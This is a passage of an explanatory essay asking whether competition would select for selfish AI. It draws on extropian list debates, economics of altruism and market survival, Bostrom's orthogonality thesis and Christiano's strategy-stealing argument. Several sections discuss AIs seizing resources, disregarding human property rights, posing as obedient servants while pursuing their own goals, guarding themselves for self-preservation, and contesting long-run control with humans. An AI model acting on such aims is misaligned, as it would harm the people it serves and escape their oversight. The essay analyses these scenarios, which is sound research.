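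He no longer trusted intelligence after the reversal, but his answer to Burch still held. A designed mind need not start out either selfish or kind. An AI that fills the solar system with idle computers is hardly selfish if it isn't keeping them for its own welfare, survival or wealth, but that doesn't help the people it destroys along the way.

### Piecing together the case for selfish AI

The parts of the argument from competition for wages to selfish AI are scattered over several years of posts on the list, most of them replies to other questions. Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument in a single message.

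Clemmensen (1998) expected different researchers to give their AIs different goals, and thought it very likely that at least one would choose "enhance your intelligence". Another list member wondered whether an AI might decide that life was pointless and switch itself off. Clemmensen answered that this would matter only if every AI did so, since one that chose to extend itself would be enough.

The argument also depends on thin margins. In July 2000 Robert Bradbury asked whether copied workers would compete until their pay barely covered hardware and energy. Hanson agreed that they would, once enough competitors had entered the market. Until then, the first company to run uploads might earn more from intellectual property that its rivals could not yet replace.

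The third part concerns motives. In 1996, Hanson had named evolutionary selection as one process that makes preferences converge, and said it favours preferences that give weight to long-term returns. In July 1998 he proposed predicting future beings' motives from those that selection favours and those inherited from present creatures. He doubted that greater intelligence would change motives much by itself, though it would let those who want to be selected see what selection favours and act on it early.

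Together with Hanson's warning about bred morality, these posts make a serious argument that AIs will begin with many different goals, competition will leave them little to spare, and those that put everything into growth will come to outnumber the rest. But none of the posts gets from growth to selfishness. An AI might expand for its own enjoyment, to cure diseases later, or because expansion is all it wants, and selection would favor all three equally if they expanded equally fast.

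Den Otter, the list member who argued most directly for selfishness, did not rely on selection. In August 1999 he wrote that a minimal amount of selfishness is necessary to survive, and that survival is the basic prerequisite for everything else. Yudkowsky's counterexample was someone whose goal is to maximise human pleasure, who might have good reason to die for it. Survival is useful for most goals, but that doesn't make it useful for every goal, let alone a final goal in itself. Den Otter then claimed that all people are pleasure-seekers underneath, but even if true, that is a fact about people, not about rational agents in general. When Yudkowsky asked how one would program selfishness into an AI, den Otter proposed to "make survival the Prime Directive". That rather supports Yudkowsky, since it treats selfishness as something a programmer has to add.

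Yudkowsky was explaining what an AI would want when its builders first switched it on, and Hanson was predicting which AIs would be common after a long competition. Both could be right, since the first depends on design and the second on selection. They disagreed about whether the long competition would happen. Yudkowsky expected a rapid leap to superintelligence. He ended his reply to Burch by noting that an AI able to replace human programmers could rewrite its own source code, "and we all know what happens then". Max More had argued on the list that even superintelligent beings should benefit from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter found it hard to imagine why such a being would need peers when it could simply manufacture more computing modules, and Yudkowsky agreed. A mind like that would have no employer or wage, and perhaps no rival to undercut it. Hanson expected great powers to evolve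 from smaller ones, in which case a good design would determine only what AIs are like when the competition begins.

### Servants that underbid egoists

Even if many AIs compete, lower wages may not favour selfish ones. In the market for lawyers, Carla's computer cost 20 a year and she would work for 25. If an equally good contract-law program wants nothing for itself, its owner can offer its work at 20. Carla then drops out as soon as the wage falls below 25, just as Dora dropped out below 28. An AI that insisted on a salary to spend as it liked would drop out too, so by this reasoning the market favours AIs that want nothing for themselves.

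Hanson's own figures suggest that buyers would push hard for lower prices. Bradbury thought that campaigners might persuade the public to prefer the services of real people. Hanson called the idea crazy, because people like goods and services and don't care much where they come from. He said no amount of preaching would stop people from buying the services of uploads when a human cost $50,000 a year and an upload $500. If buyers are that indifferent, they won't pay extra for what an AI wants for itself either. An AI that cost $500 a year and wanted another $100 for itself would be 20 percent more expensive than an equally good one that wanted nothing for itself.

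*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that selection would probably favor "pro-work individuals". It adds that artificial minds may in the long run not be conscious, if consciousness doesn't help them earn wages. In his answer to Burch, Yudkowsky imagined a milder version, in which programmers could compile most jobs into "unselfaware subroutines" that called on the full AI for a few seconds once an hour. The cheapest worker might then have no welfare of its own to be selfish about. It would not be an altruist either, since it would have nothing to give up and would care about nobody.

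Underbidding would not separate altruistic AIs from every kind of selfish one, though. An AI that wants only to go on existing would also work for 20, because it gets what it wants whenever a client pays for its computer. So would an AI that wants as many copies of itself as possible, or one that plans to collect its reward later, when its clients have come to depend on it. Underbidding drives out AIs that want to spend money on themselves now.

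The servant's owner may also be selfish. An obedient program will work as cheaply for a selfish owner as for a generous one, and whatever it earns above its costs goes to the owner. In the July 2000 exchange, Hanson expected companies to own most of the first uploads, because running uploads would become profitable well before most people could afford to upload themselves safely. He did not claim to know how widely people would share in that ownership, and in his debate with Hughes he said his scenario was consistent with both high and low concentration of capital. If the machines are obedient, the selection claim applies to their owners, who compete more like the two shopkeepers.

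### Could an economy of egoists hold together?

Others had argued from economics that because capitalist societies outproduce communist ones, a community of self-interested AIs should outcompete one with shared, benevolent goals. Yudkowsky replied in *Creating Friendly AI* that people in communist states had their own interests, whatever values they were supposed to have, while AIs that really shared their goals would not have that conflict. If giving the most resources to the most effective thinkers worked best, they could do that, and if a market worked best, they could run one among themselves and act as though they were selfish. Truly selfish AIs could use only arrangements that suited each participant.

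Suppose one AI holds a rack of processors that another could use ten times as productively. If they share a goal, the first hands the rack over. If they are selfish, the first wants payment and some assurance of receiving it. With so much to gain, they will probably reach a deal, but they have to use some resources on bargaining and enforcement. However, Yudkowsky compares whole communities, so his comparison doesn't cover what happens when an egoist joins the benevolent community, accepts the processors and never gives anything back.

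The cost of enforcement came up again in late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI in a long series of blog posts. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's analyses were full of opaque agents that Hanson assumed to be much like humans, only cheaper and more numerous. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson (2008) found this odd, because critics usually accuse economists of leaving the humanity out. Economists commonly assume that agents live forever, make no mistakes and have stable, selfish, material desires. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or people.

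Yudkowsky had also written that if human beings were genuinely selfish, the economy would fall apart or would have to spend "vastly greater resources policing itself". He thought a global economy depends on evolved human instincts for working in groups. Hanson replied that economists understand well how selfish creatures can cooperate. He said an economy of such creatures might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but not vastly more, and a global economy would survive. He suspected this disagreement explained why Yudkowsky feared an explosion of AI capability even if it was spread across many systems.

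Neither of them estimated the amount of extra policing, which matters for selection. If egoists have to spend another 2 percent of their output on guards, auditors and courts, a group of trustworthy AIs has a small advantage, which it could easily lose by giving too much away. If the figure is 30 percent, egoists would struggle to compete with such a group. So if Yudkowsky is right to be pessimistic about selfish economies, altruists benefit, provided that they can find one another and keep egoists out.

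AIs may be able to do that better than people can. Hanson suggested that they might reveal the insides of their minds to show that they were committed to an action or honest about a belief. He saw that an AI could still deceive itself in the process that produced the belief, and proposed audit trails to expose this. In the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan had guessed that directly linked minds might be more reliable and honest because they would have less individual self-interest. Such inspection would also help selfish AIs, since an egoist that can prove it will keep a contract needs less policing. But it would make it harder for a patient egoist to pass as a servant by bidding like one.

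One commenter on Hanson's post was also uneasy about his assumption that self-modifying AIs would preserve the property rights of their human creators, and wanted extremely strong arguments before relying on it. Selfish AIs might police their dealings with one another very well, because each can retaliate or take its business elsewhere. Human shareholders who can do neither would have much less protection.

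## Whether rationality requires selfish goals

The extropians mostly argued about whether an AI's selfish goals would come from a designer, human ancestry or a long competition. A rational egoist's argument doesn't depend on any of these sources. If rationality itself requires self-interest, a kind AI is making a mistake, whoever built it and whether or not it has rivals. If it is also clever enough to notice and correct the mistake, it will stop being kind.

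### The long-term egoist

In June 1998 the extropians discussed whether rationality requires selfish goals in a thread called "Ethics, Egoism, and Rationality". One member, DanF, argued that egoism defeats itself because if it is rational for one person, it is rational for everyone, and each person is worse off in a world of egoists. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects who each act selfishly both do worse than if they had both kept silent.

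Lee Daniel Crocker (1998) replied that this refutes only short-sighted egoism. People get most of what they value by dealing with others repeatedly, so criminals do far worse than egoists who think ahead and cooperate. He thought extropians had even more reason to think ahead, since they hoped never to die.

Suppose two traders each gain 3 from an honest exchange and 1 from an exchange in which both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If they meet only once, cheating earns more whatever the other trader does. Now suppose that after every exchange they deal again with probability w, and that a trader who has been cheated once cheats in every later exchange. Staying honest then earns 3/(1 − w) on average, and cheating from the start earns 5 + w/(1 − w). Honesty earns at least as much as cheating when w is one half or more. At w = 0.9, honesty earns 30 and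 cheating earns 14.

So Crocker was right that egoists can have good reasons to cooperate, but he went too far in saying that the dilemma doesn't apply to repeated dealings. At w = 0.3, an egoist still does better by cheating, and so does one who is about to leave town or is sure that nobody will find out.

DanF's argument fails for a different reason. Egoism is the view that each person should do what is best for himself. It doesn't imply that things will go well if everyone does this, and a thief can consistently want everyone else to be honest.

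But Crocker's reply doesn't show that rationality requires egoism either. He called egoism superior to utilitarianism "in every respect", but he judged them by what each person gets out of them, which is the egoist's own standard. An altruist with an equally long life could make the same honest deals, earn the same 30 and give some of it away.

A better argument for rational egoism starts from the thought that my own toothache plainly gives me a reason to see a dentist, while it takes some explaining why a stranger's toothache gives me a reason to pay for their treatment. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick counted egoism and utilitarianism as two supreme principles that he could not reconcile without religion. But this makes egoism only one of two defensible positions, and the claim that rationality requires selfish goals needs it to be the only one.

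### Edgeworth's first principle

Francis Edgeworth allowed for partly altruistic agents in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), though economists often seem to have concluded that rationality requires selfishness. He made it the first principle of economics that every agent is "actuated only by self-interest", but on the same page he described "impure" characters between the pure egoist and the pure utilitarian, for whom another person's happiness "counts for a fraction" of their own. If Dora values a dollar in a patient's hands at 40 cents in her own, she will give up a dollar whenever it brings the patient more than $2.50.

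Edgeworth thought most real people were like this. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) asked why Edgeworth then built a theory on an assumption he believed to be false. One reason is that Edgeworth thought the assumption was roughly true of the two activities he was studying, war and contract. He used "war" broadly enough to include a dealer cutting prices without a rival's consent.

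Edgeworth was also answering an abstract question, which philosophers had debated for a century, about how far selfish behaviour could serve the general good. He showed that, under certain assumptions, no group of traders can improve on the result of a competitive market by trading only among themselves. This theorem is about imaginary egoists and holds whether or not real people resemble them. As Sen noted, it also holds when someone enters the market with nothing and leaves with nothing.

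Edgeworth defended egoism by arguing that people at war or in trade don't behave like utilitarians. Sen objected that people can also act for groups between themselves and everybody, such as families, friends, communities and classes. A worker who refuses to cross a picket line isn't acting as a utilitarian, but she may not be acting for herself either.

### What consistency rules out

Edgeworth used "utility" to mean pleasure. The modern theory of choice requires only that a person can rank the options and that the rankings are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An economist can then give higher numbers to the options the person prefers and call the numbers utility. Sen remarked that in this "enchanted world of definitions" even a "raving altruist" will appear to be maximising their own utility, as long as they are consistent.

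One argument that rational agents are selfish uses "utility" in two senses. It says that rational agents maximise their utility, that an agent's utility is its own benefit, and that rational agents are therefore selfish. In the first step "utility" means a score that records what the agent prefers, and in the second it means how well the agent's own life goes. If Dora gives 3 to the hospital, the gift gets a higher score than keeping the money because she chose it. The score doesn't show whether she meant to benefit herself or the patients. The argument repeats, in economists' language, the mistake of calling a soldier who throws himself on a grenade selfish because he did what he most wanted to do. Sen pointed out that Joseph Butler argued against this mistake in sermons of the 1720s.

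The usual defence of consistent preferences is the money pump, which Hanson (2001) describes with three goods in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off*. Suppose a traveller prefers Rome to Paris, Oslo to Rome and Paris to Oslo, and holds a ticket to Paris. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Rome, then Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Paris, charging $1 each time. The traveller accepts every swap and ends up with the original ticket and $3 less, and the dealer can then repeat the cycle.

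The traveller's preferences are all about his own holiday, so selfishness doesn't protect him from exploitation. Dora would rather give $3 to the hospital than to a school, and would rather give it to the school than keep it. A dealer might charge her a small fee to move the money from her pocket to the school, and another to move it from the school to the hospital. After that she wants no further trade. She has less money than before, but the hospital has more, which is what she wanted. The dealer could keep going only if she also preferred keeping the money to giving it to the hospital, and then the problem would be her circular preferences, not her generosity. A swindler could still trick her into giving to a fake hospital, but he could also trick an egoist into buying fake shares.

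Hanson doubts that fear of exploitation is a good reason to be consistent. People in a group usually want different things, so an outsider can make money as a middleman between them, and the group is usually better off for it. He suspects that people prize consistency in individuals partly because it shows off a good mind. If he is right, rationality may require even less than textbooks say, which would not support the egoist's claim that it requires selfish goals.

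To show that rationality requires selfishness, an egoist has to say that some goals are irrational in themselves, however consistent they are with each other. Some philosophers think this about certain preferences. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit called this irrational, although the man might plan perfectly well.

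If Parfit is right, consistent goals can still be irrational, and perhaps altruistic ones are. But his example is awkward for egoists, who ignore some pains because of who has them, much as the man ignores some because of the day they happen. An egoist can answer that whose pain it is matters in a way the day of the week doesn't. That may well justify caring more about one's own pain than a stranger's, but it is much harder to see how it would make caring about the stranger's pain a mistake.

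### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen criticized the assumption that people pursue their own interest in every act. He wrote that none of his criticisms depended on how anyone defined "rational". He also named two ways in which concern for others enters people's choices.

Sen called it sympathy if hearing about the torture of others makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel any worse but you think it wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. He regarded action based on sympathy as in an important sense egoistic, because the person who helps is relieving their own distress or adding to their own pleasure. On his first definition, commitment means choosing an option that you believe will leave you worse off than another available one.

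That definition misses people who do the right thing and happen to gain by it, so Sen also asked whether the person would have made the same choice if they had expected it to reduce their own welfare. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for acting, not in how the actor expects to feel afterwards. He also points out that sympathy can be a mere feeling that leads to no action.

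Suppose the thought of untreated patients makes Dora miserable. She can give 3 to the hospital or spend 1 on a pill that would stop the misery for a year. If she only wants relief, she will take the pill and save 2. If she refuses it and gives to the hospital, she wants the patients to get treatment, whatever that does for her mood. Only in the second case is she altruistic, in the sense of having others' welfare among her final goals. Without the pill, she might donate in either case, so an observer might not be able to tell which goal she has.

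Sen thought commitment breaks the link between what a person chooses and what is good for that person. Economists use one ranking to describe someone's interests, welfare, moral judgments and actual choices. Sen wrote that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed that people also have metarankings, or rankings of their rankings. Dora might have one ranking by her own comfort and another by the good of the patients, and wish she acted on the second more often.

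A defender of the standard theory could reply that whatever Dora finally does can still fit into one consistent ranking. That is often true, so the theory is compatible with commitment, and we can't infer from the ranking alone that she was selfish.

### Generosity at different prices

Sen complained in 1977 that hardly anyone had systematically tested whether people's everyday choices are consistent. In *Giving According to GARP*, James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) tested whether people's choices about giving are. They asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. A token might be worth 3 points if the student kept it and 1 point if the other student got it, or the other way round, and each point was worth 10 cents. Each student made eight such decisions, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters then paid out one of them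 at random.

Changing the value of the tokens changes the price of giving. If a token is worth 3 points kept and 1 point passed, giving the other person a point costs 3 points. If the values are reversed, it costs a third of a point. Four imaginary students might divide 40 tokens like this:

| Student | Points when giving is expensive (3 kept, 1 passed) | Points when giving is cheap (1 kept, 3 passed) |
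|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 120 for self, 0 for other | 40 for self, 0 for other |
| Always splits the points equally | 30 for self, 30 for other | 30 for self, 30 for other |
| Gives tokens to whoever gets more from them | 120 for self, 0 for other | 0 for self, 120 for other |
| Contradicts herself | 15 for self, 35 for other | 35 for self, 15 for other |

In the first decision, the last student chose 15 points for herself and 35 for the other person. She could have reversed those amounts with tokens to spare, so she seems to prefer the more generous division. In the second decision, she could have had that generous division with tokens to spare, but she chose 35 for herself and 15 for the other person. No stable preference that values points for either person can explain both choices. The other three students each choose consistently, although they disagree completely about how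 much to give.

The GARP of the title is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which applies the same idea to longer chains of choices. If a person's choices show that they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they must not pick C when they could have had A with something left over. The axiom rules out the kind of circular preferences that a money pump exploits. If a person's choices satisfy it, some well-behaved utility function could have produced them.

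Of the 176 students, 158 had no violations. For 14 of the other 18, a tiny change in one or more choices would have removed the violations, and Andreoni and Miller counted only three students' violations as serious. So about 98 percent passed if small violations are ignored. Passing by chance was unlikely, since 78 percent of simulated random choosers failed with eight decisions and 95 percent failed with eleven.

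Forty students, or 23 percent, kept every token in every decision. Another 14 percent always gave both people equal payoffs, and 6 percent gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The rest fitted none of these patterns exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each of them to the nearest pattern, the selfish and nearly selfish together made up 47 percent of the students. The share counted as selfish therefore depends on how much generosity the definition allows. Some of the 40 who gave nothing might also have given at a lower price than any the experiment offered.

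On average, the students gave away 23 percent of their tokens when a token was worth the same to both people. They gave away 37 percent when giving the other person a point meant losing a quarter of a point, and 9 percent when it meant losing four points. In a later review of the experiment, Eckel says the students responded much as shoppers respond to prices and income.

A few students gave up their own money to make someone else poorer. Envy of this kind is as much a departure from self-interest as charity is. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller fixed the division of points and let the students choose what each point was worth, from nothing to 10 cents. At 10 cents a point, one division would give the student $1 and the other person $13. A selfish student would always choose 10 cents. Eight of the 34 sometimes chose less, mostly when the other person stood to get more than they did.

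The experiment shows that generous behaviour can be as consistent as consumer choices. It is weaker evidence about motives, because a student who gave tokens away to feel good, or to avoid looking mean, would pass the test as easily as a committed altruist. Andreoni and Miller mention two other experiments in which even the researchers could not tell who had given what. Average giving in those was only 9 and 15 percent, so some of the generosity in ordinary experiments is probably for show. A rational egoist can no longer say that the givers were confused, but could still insist that they were consistently mistaken.

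### Almost any goal, almost any intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A mind could use that skill to cure diseases, to count the grains of sand on a beach or to keep itself alive for ever. If he is right, a mind far more intelligent than an economics student's wouldn't necessarily conclude that generosity is pointless.

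He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He doesn't assume that morality is a matter of taste. Even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational agent, a machine could be superb at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Similarly, if rational egoism were true and everyone ought to be selfish, a brilliant planner could still fail to recognize this or be unmoved by it.

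*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, supports the thesis with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip they made. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same planning without being paid. The same argument applies to altruistic goals. If a selfish genius could work out how to save the most patients for a large enough reward, an equally capable mind could do it because it wants the patients to live. The article explicitly rejects the idea that every AI, whatever its design, will end up with its own survival as its only final goal.

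An altruist wouldn't necessarily become selfish by thinking harder about its goals, either. In another of the article's examples, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want the deaths that would follow. Dora would, for the same reason, refuse a pill that made her indifferent to patients, and Carla would presumably refuse one that made her care about them.

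Bostrom describes a few cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals. In one, others may refuse to trade with an agent that will cheat as soon as it benefits from cheating. If the agent can rewrite its goals and let others inspect them, it might therefore make keeping its promises a final goal. Crocker's far-sighted egoist, given these abilities, would have a selfish reason to stop being purely selfish, and might soon do so.

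An observer can also infer little about an agent's final goals from selfish-looking behaviour. Yudkowsky's traffic AI guarded its memory for the sake of the traffic. Bostrom argues that agents with very different goals will often protect themselves and seek the same useful things for similar reasons.

The orthogonality thesis is only that such minds are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that this does not make them easy to build. We also can't infer from the thesis how many would survive a long competition. An altruistic AI, like the generous shopkeeper, could reason flawlessly and still lose its customers.

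Arbital's article has a heading for this problem, "Selection filters", but under it is only a note to cover arguments from evolution and the more serious worries that arise if many powerful AIs compete. In the comments, one sceptic complains that the thesis is either true and useless or useful and implausible, since its defenders already exclude circular goals and may have to exclude others. Excluding circular goals does not rule out altruistic ones. The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a more troubling suggestion, that systems that simply want to reproduce and expand their influence might be more efficient than the rest.

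## Whether giving drives the giver out of the market

Since 1950, economists have studied whether competition drives out firms and investors who don't maximize profit as textbooks assume. They had incompetence in mind rather than generosity, but a donation takes money out of a business in much the same way as a bad decision does, so most of their results also apply to the generous shopkeeper.

### Firms that don't maximise profit

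Alchian argued that a firm need not do very well to survive, and compared business to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is loafing. In 1953 Milton Friedman made the bolder claim that firms that act as if they were maximising profit will grow, and that the rest will lose money until they close or somebody outside supports them. He concluded that economists could safely assume that firms maximise profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how later economists tried to prove Friedman's claim and where the proofs failed.

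A firm that makes too little money can use up its past profits or fail to find investors. Suppose a shop earns 10 a year and its charter requires it to give 2 of that to a hospital. Investors who want a return of 5 percent will pay 200 for a shop that gives nothing away but only 160 for this one, so it will struggle to raise money for a second branch. The founder can avoid this problem by having the shop pay all its profit to its owners and giving away her own dividends. Investors will then value the shop at 200, and only her own fortune will grow more slowly.

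Friedman's argument has problems even when applied to firms that give nothing away. In a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter with fixed prices, profit-maximisers take over because they have the most profit to reinvest. But when Blume and Easley let prices adjust, a firm's profitability depended on how much capital its rivals had. The market might then never settle down, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones.

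In 1999 Dutta and Radner found a more basic problem. They defined a profit-maximising firm as one that makes its expected dividends worth as much as possible to its owners today. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out everything above it, because owners would rather have money now than later. Suppose a shop keeps 50,000 in reserve and has a one-in-three chance each year of losing 10,000. Five such losses in a row would bankrupt it, which would take about 360 years on average. A shop that let its reserve keep growing might never fail. So the firms most likely to survive are not the ones whose dividends are worth most to their owners, and the risk of failure is the same whether the owners spend those dividends on themselves or give them away.

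### Counting what flows out

Similar arithmetic applies to private fortunes. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and earn the same return. Each year, after the return is added, the first pays out a fraction a of her wealth and the second pays out a fraction b of his. After t years, the ratio of her wealth to his is ((1 − a) / (1 − b))^t, whatever return they earn.

| Her yearly outflow | His yearly outflow | Her wealth relative to his after 70 years | After 500 years |
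|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, all given away | nothing | 0.49 | 0.007 |
| 1 percent, all given away | 3 percent, all on himself | 4.2 | 27,000 |
| 1 percent given away, 2 percent on herself | 3 percent, all on himself | 1 | 1 |
| 5 percent, all given away | 3 percent, all on himself | 0.23 | 0.00003 |

After 70 years, a donor who gives away 1 percent of her wealth a year has about half as much as a rival who spends nothing, and after 500 years she has less than 1 percent as much. But after 70 years she is about four times richer than a selfish rival who consumes 3 percent a year. These figures assume that she lives on a wage. If she lives on her investments instead, she can spend 2 percent on herself, give away 1 percent and stay as rich as the selfish rival indefinitely.

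Whether giving drives the giver out of the market depends only on the giver's total spending, including gifts, whoever benefits from it. A rival who spends nothing for 500 years would have to want wealth for its own sake, or be saving it for something.

A small difference in skill can also outweigh a gift. If a rival spends nothing and earns 5 percent a year, a donor who gives away 1 percent of their wealth each year needs to earn about 6.1 percent to keep up.

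### Who survives in a complete market

The arithmetic takes each person's spending and returns as given, but in a real market both depend on prices. Blume and Easley have studied investors who trade with one another in a complete market. In such a market, for any future event, such as rain in Oslo on a certain day in 2090, people can buy or sell a contract that pays 1 if it happens and nothing otherwise.

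In their 1992 model, each investor follows a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among these contracts. If one investor's rule always gives her share of total wealth the highest expected growth rate, she eventually owns everything. Her rule does this if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and divides her savings among the contracts according to the true probabilities.

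Maximizing the growth rate of wealth is different from maximizing expected profit. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and somebody offers even odds on it. A gambler who bets half her money on heads each time expects to gain 10 percent per bet, and one who bets a fifth expects to gain only 4 percent. But the bold gambler loses so much when the coin lands tails that her wealth shrinks by about 3 percent per bet in the long run, while the cautious gambler's grows by 2 percent. A fifth is the bet size that maximizes long-run growth here, according to a formula called the Kelly rule.

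Altruists may be especially tempted to bet too much, because a second million may pay to treat as many patients as the first, whereas a second yacht is worth less to its owner than the first. A donor who wanted to maximise the expected number of patients treated might bet everything on every toss, which would leave her about one chance in 27,000 of having any money after 20 tosses.

Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley more generally in 2006, studied investors who choose their saving and investments to suit their own preferences. Suppose that Dora and Carla have retired from the law and live on their investments. Dora's discount factor, the weight she gives to next year relative to this year, is 0.99, and Carla's is 0.97. Write u′ for the value a person puts on one more unit of spending, which falls as she spends more. If both women know the true probabilities, they will trade until, in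 every year t,

u′(Carla's spending) / u′(Dora's spending) = k · (0.99 / 0.97)^t

where k is a constant. The right-hand side grows by about 2 percent a year without limit. The theorem assumes that the economy's output has an upper bound, so Dora's spending has one too, and an extra unit can never become worthless to her. The value of an extra unit to Carla must therefore rise without limit, which happens only if her spending shrinks towards nothing.

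The proof doesn't depend on what Dora buys. If she spends her money on treating the sick and Carla spends hers on sports cars, the more patient of the two still wins. If they are equally patient and equally well informed, both survive.

Mistaken beliefs also count against an investor. For events like repeated coin tosses, each investor has a handicap of

−ln β + Σ p · ln(p / q)

where β is her discount factor, p the true probability of each outcome and q the probability she gives it. Investors with the lowest handicap survive, and all the others vanish. Suppose Dora thinks the coin from the earlier example is fair. Her impatience adds 0.010 to her handicap and her mistake adds 0.020, for a total of 0.030. Carla knows the true odds, but her impatience alone gives her a handicap of 0.030. To three decimal places they are tied, so Dora's one false belief has cost her almost her entire lead.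 An altruist who lets hope colour her forecasts could lose to a selfish realist in this way.

Attitudes to risk, which could ruin an investor in the 1992 model, don't appear in this formula, but they matter again if the economy keeps growing. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, found that an investor survives only if she has the lowest value of a survival index that combines accuracy, patience and risk aversion. With steady growth at rate g and correct beliefs, the index reduces to ρ + γg, where ρ is her yearly impatience and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value for her. In this model, γ also sets her aversion to risk. Investors in a growing economy expect to be richer later, when extra money will mean less to them, so those with a high γ spend more now.

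This could help altruists. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year. Carla's impatience is 1 percent and her γ is 3, because each additional sports car pleases her much less than the last. Her index is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Dora's impatience is 2 percent, but her γ is only 1, because there are always more patients to help. Her index is 2 + 1 × 2 = 4. Dora's index is lower, so she survives even though she is less patient. A donor devoted to one small village would not have this advantage, because donations would soon meet the village's urgent needs.

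### What the theorems leave out

Real markets are far from complete. People can't sell most of their future wages in advance or insure against every kind of bad luck. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets well-informed investors can disappear from the market. Suppose an asset pays 5 a year, and optimists who expect it to pay 10 bid its price up from 100 to 150. A realist now sees a return of 3.3 percent and sensibly decides to save less and spend more. The optimists keep saving and may end up with all the wealth.

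The theorems also assume that people keep their contracts, that nobody uses wealth to buy an army or change the law, and that each investor cares only about what she buys herself. The last assumption fits Carla and her cars well enough. But if Dora wants the patients to get treatment and doesn't mind who pays for it, her best plan depends on the other donors.

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models that case with two funders who support the same cause, one more patient than the other. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder pays for everything until its money runs out, and then the patient one takes over. Until then, the patient funder gives nothing and invests, so it might look like a miser to outsiders for decades. The impatient funder can exploit this arrangement by spending faster, knowing that the other will pay later.

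### Save now, give later

The patient donor's plan is the main reply to the claim that competition eliminates altruists. She competes exactly as a miser does, and gives only when the competition is over or matters less. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argued that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has a motive to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers, so evolution doesn't favour self-interest as such. In his view, natural selection favours patience, so preferences about one's own near future will lose influence to preferences about how the world goes in the long run.

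Christiano had to explain why history doesn't look like this. Animals don't plan for distant goals, he wrote, so they evolved immediate drives that lead them to multiply. People plan better, but they can't pass their values on reliably. A founder who wants a charity to last for generations has to hire staff, and the charity's values slowly drift back to those of the people available for hire. He expected machines to overcome both limits, because they could plan over long periods and choose their successors' goals.

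In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) later applied a related idea to a contest between people and AIs that don't share their goals. In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player can do at least as well as another by copying the other's moves. Christiano assumed that for any plan the AIs could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could follow a similar plan and gain about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence they can later use for any purpose. On this assumption, altruists who start with 30 percent of the world's resources should still have about 30 percent when the struggle ends.

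Space travel is an extreme test of the idea. Suppose two civilisations set out at the same time to settle empty galaxies with self-copying probes. One wants only to spread, and the other eventually wants to fill the galaxies with happy people. Both need probes with engines, factories, shielding and huge stores of navigation data, and an instruction to make people happy later adds almost nothing to that load. If the instruction slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, a smaller setback than one badly placed dust cloud would cause.

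Even that delay would be fatal if the race went on forever, but the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race will end. The settlers of the last reachable galaxies will have no competitors left and can spend what they find there on happy lives. Probes can also check their instructions against spare copies and correct errors, so their goals need not mutate as genes do.

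### Are altruists the patient ones?

Patience helps altruists only if they are more patient than other people. Some are clearly very patient. Trammell cites a 2024 survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Of the 377 who answered a question about patience, 44 percent said they did not discount welfare at all merely for being in the future, and 10 percent said they discounted it by 5 percent a year or more. But these are unusual altruists, and they were describing their views rather than what they do with their money.

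Others can be patient too. An egoist who expects to live forever, as many extropians hoped to, might give his welfare in a thousand years the same weight as his welfare today. A miser who likes being rich can put off spending for longer than anyone. Economists have long known that in some models all wealth ends up with the most patient people, whose lending also lowers interest rates, but we can't infer from those models what these people want.

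*Should we expect the future to be good?* makes this objection to Christiano with fanatics in place of misers. Religious and political zealots care intensely about the distant future but want one that few altruists would like. In the paper's model, a group's share of the population grows if it spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads slower. Altruists who care about the long run start with 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start with 0.2 percent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The fanatics overtake the altruists after about five periods. The altruists' share keeps rising for another three periods, to about 20 percent, because both groups are still replacing everyone else, and then it dwindles.

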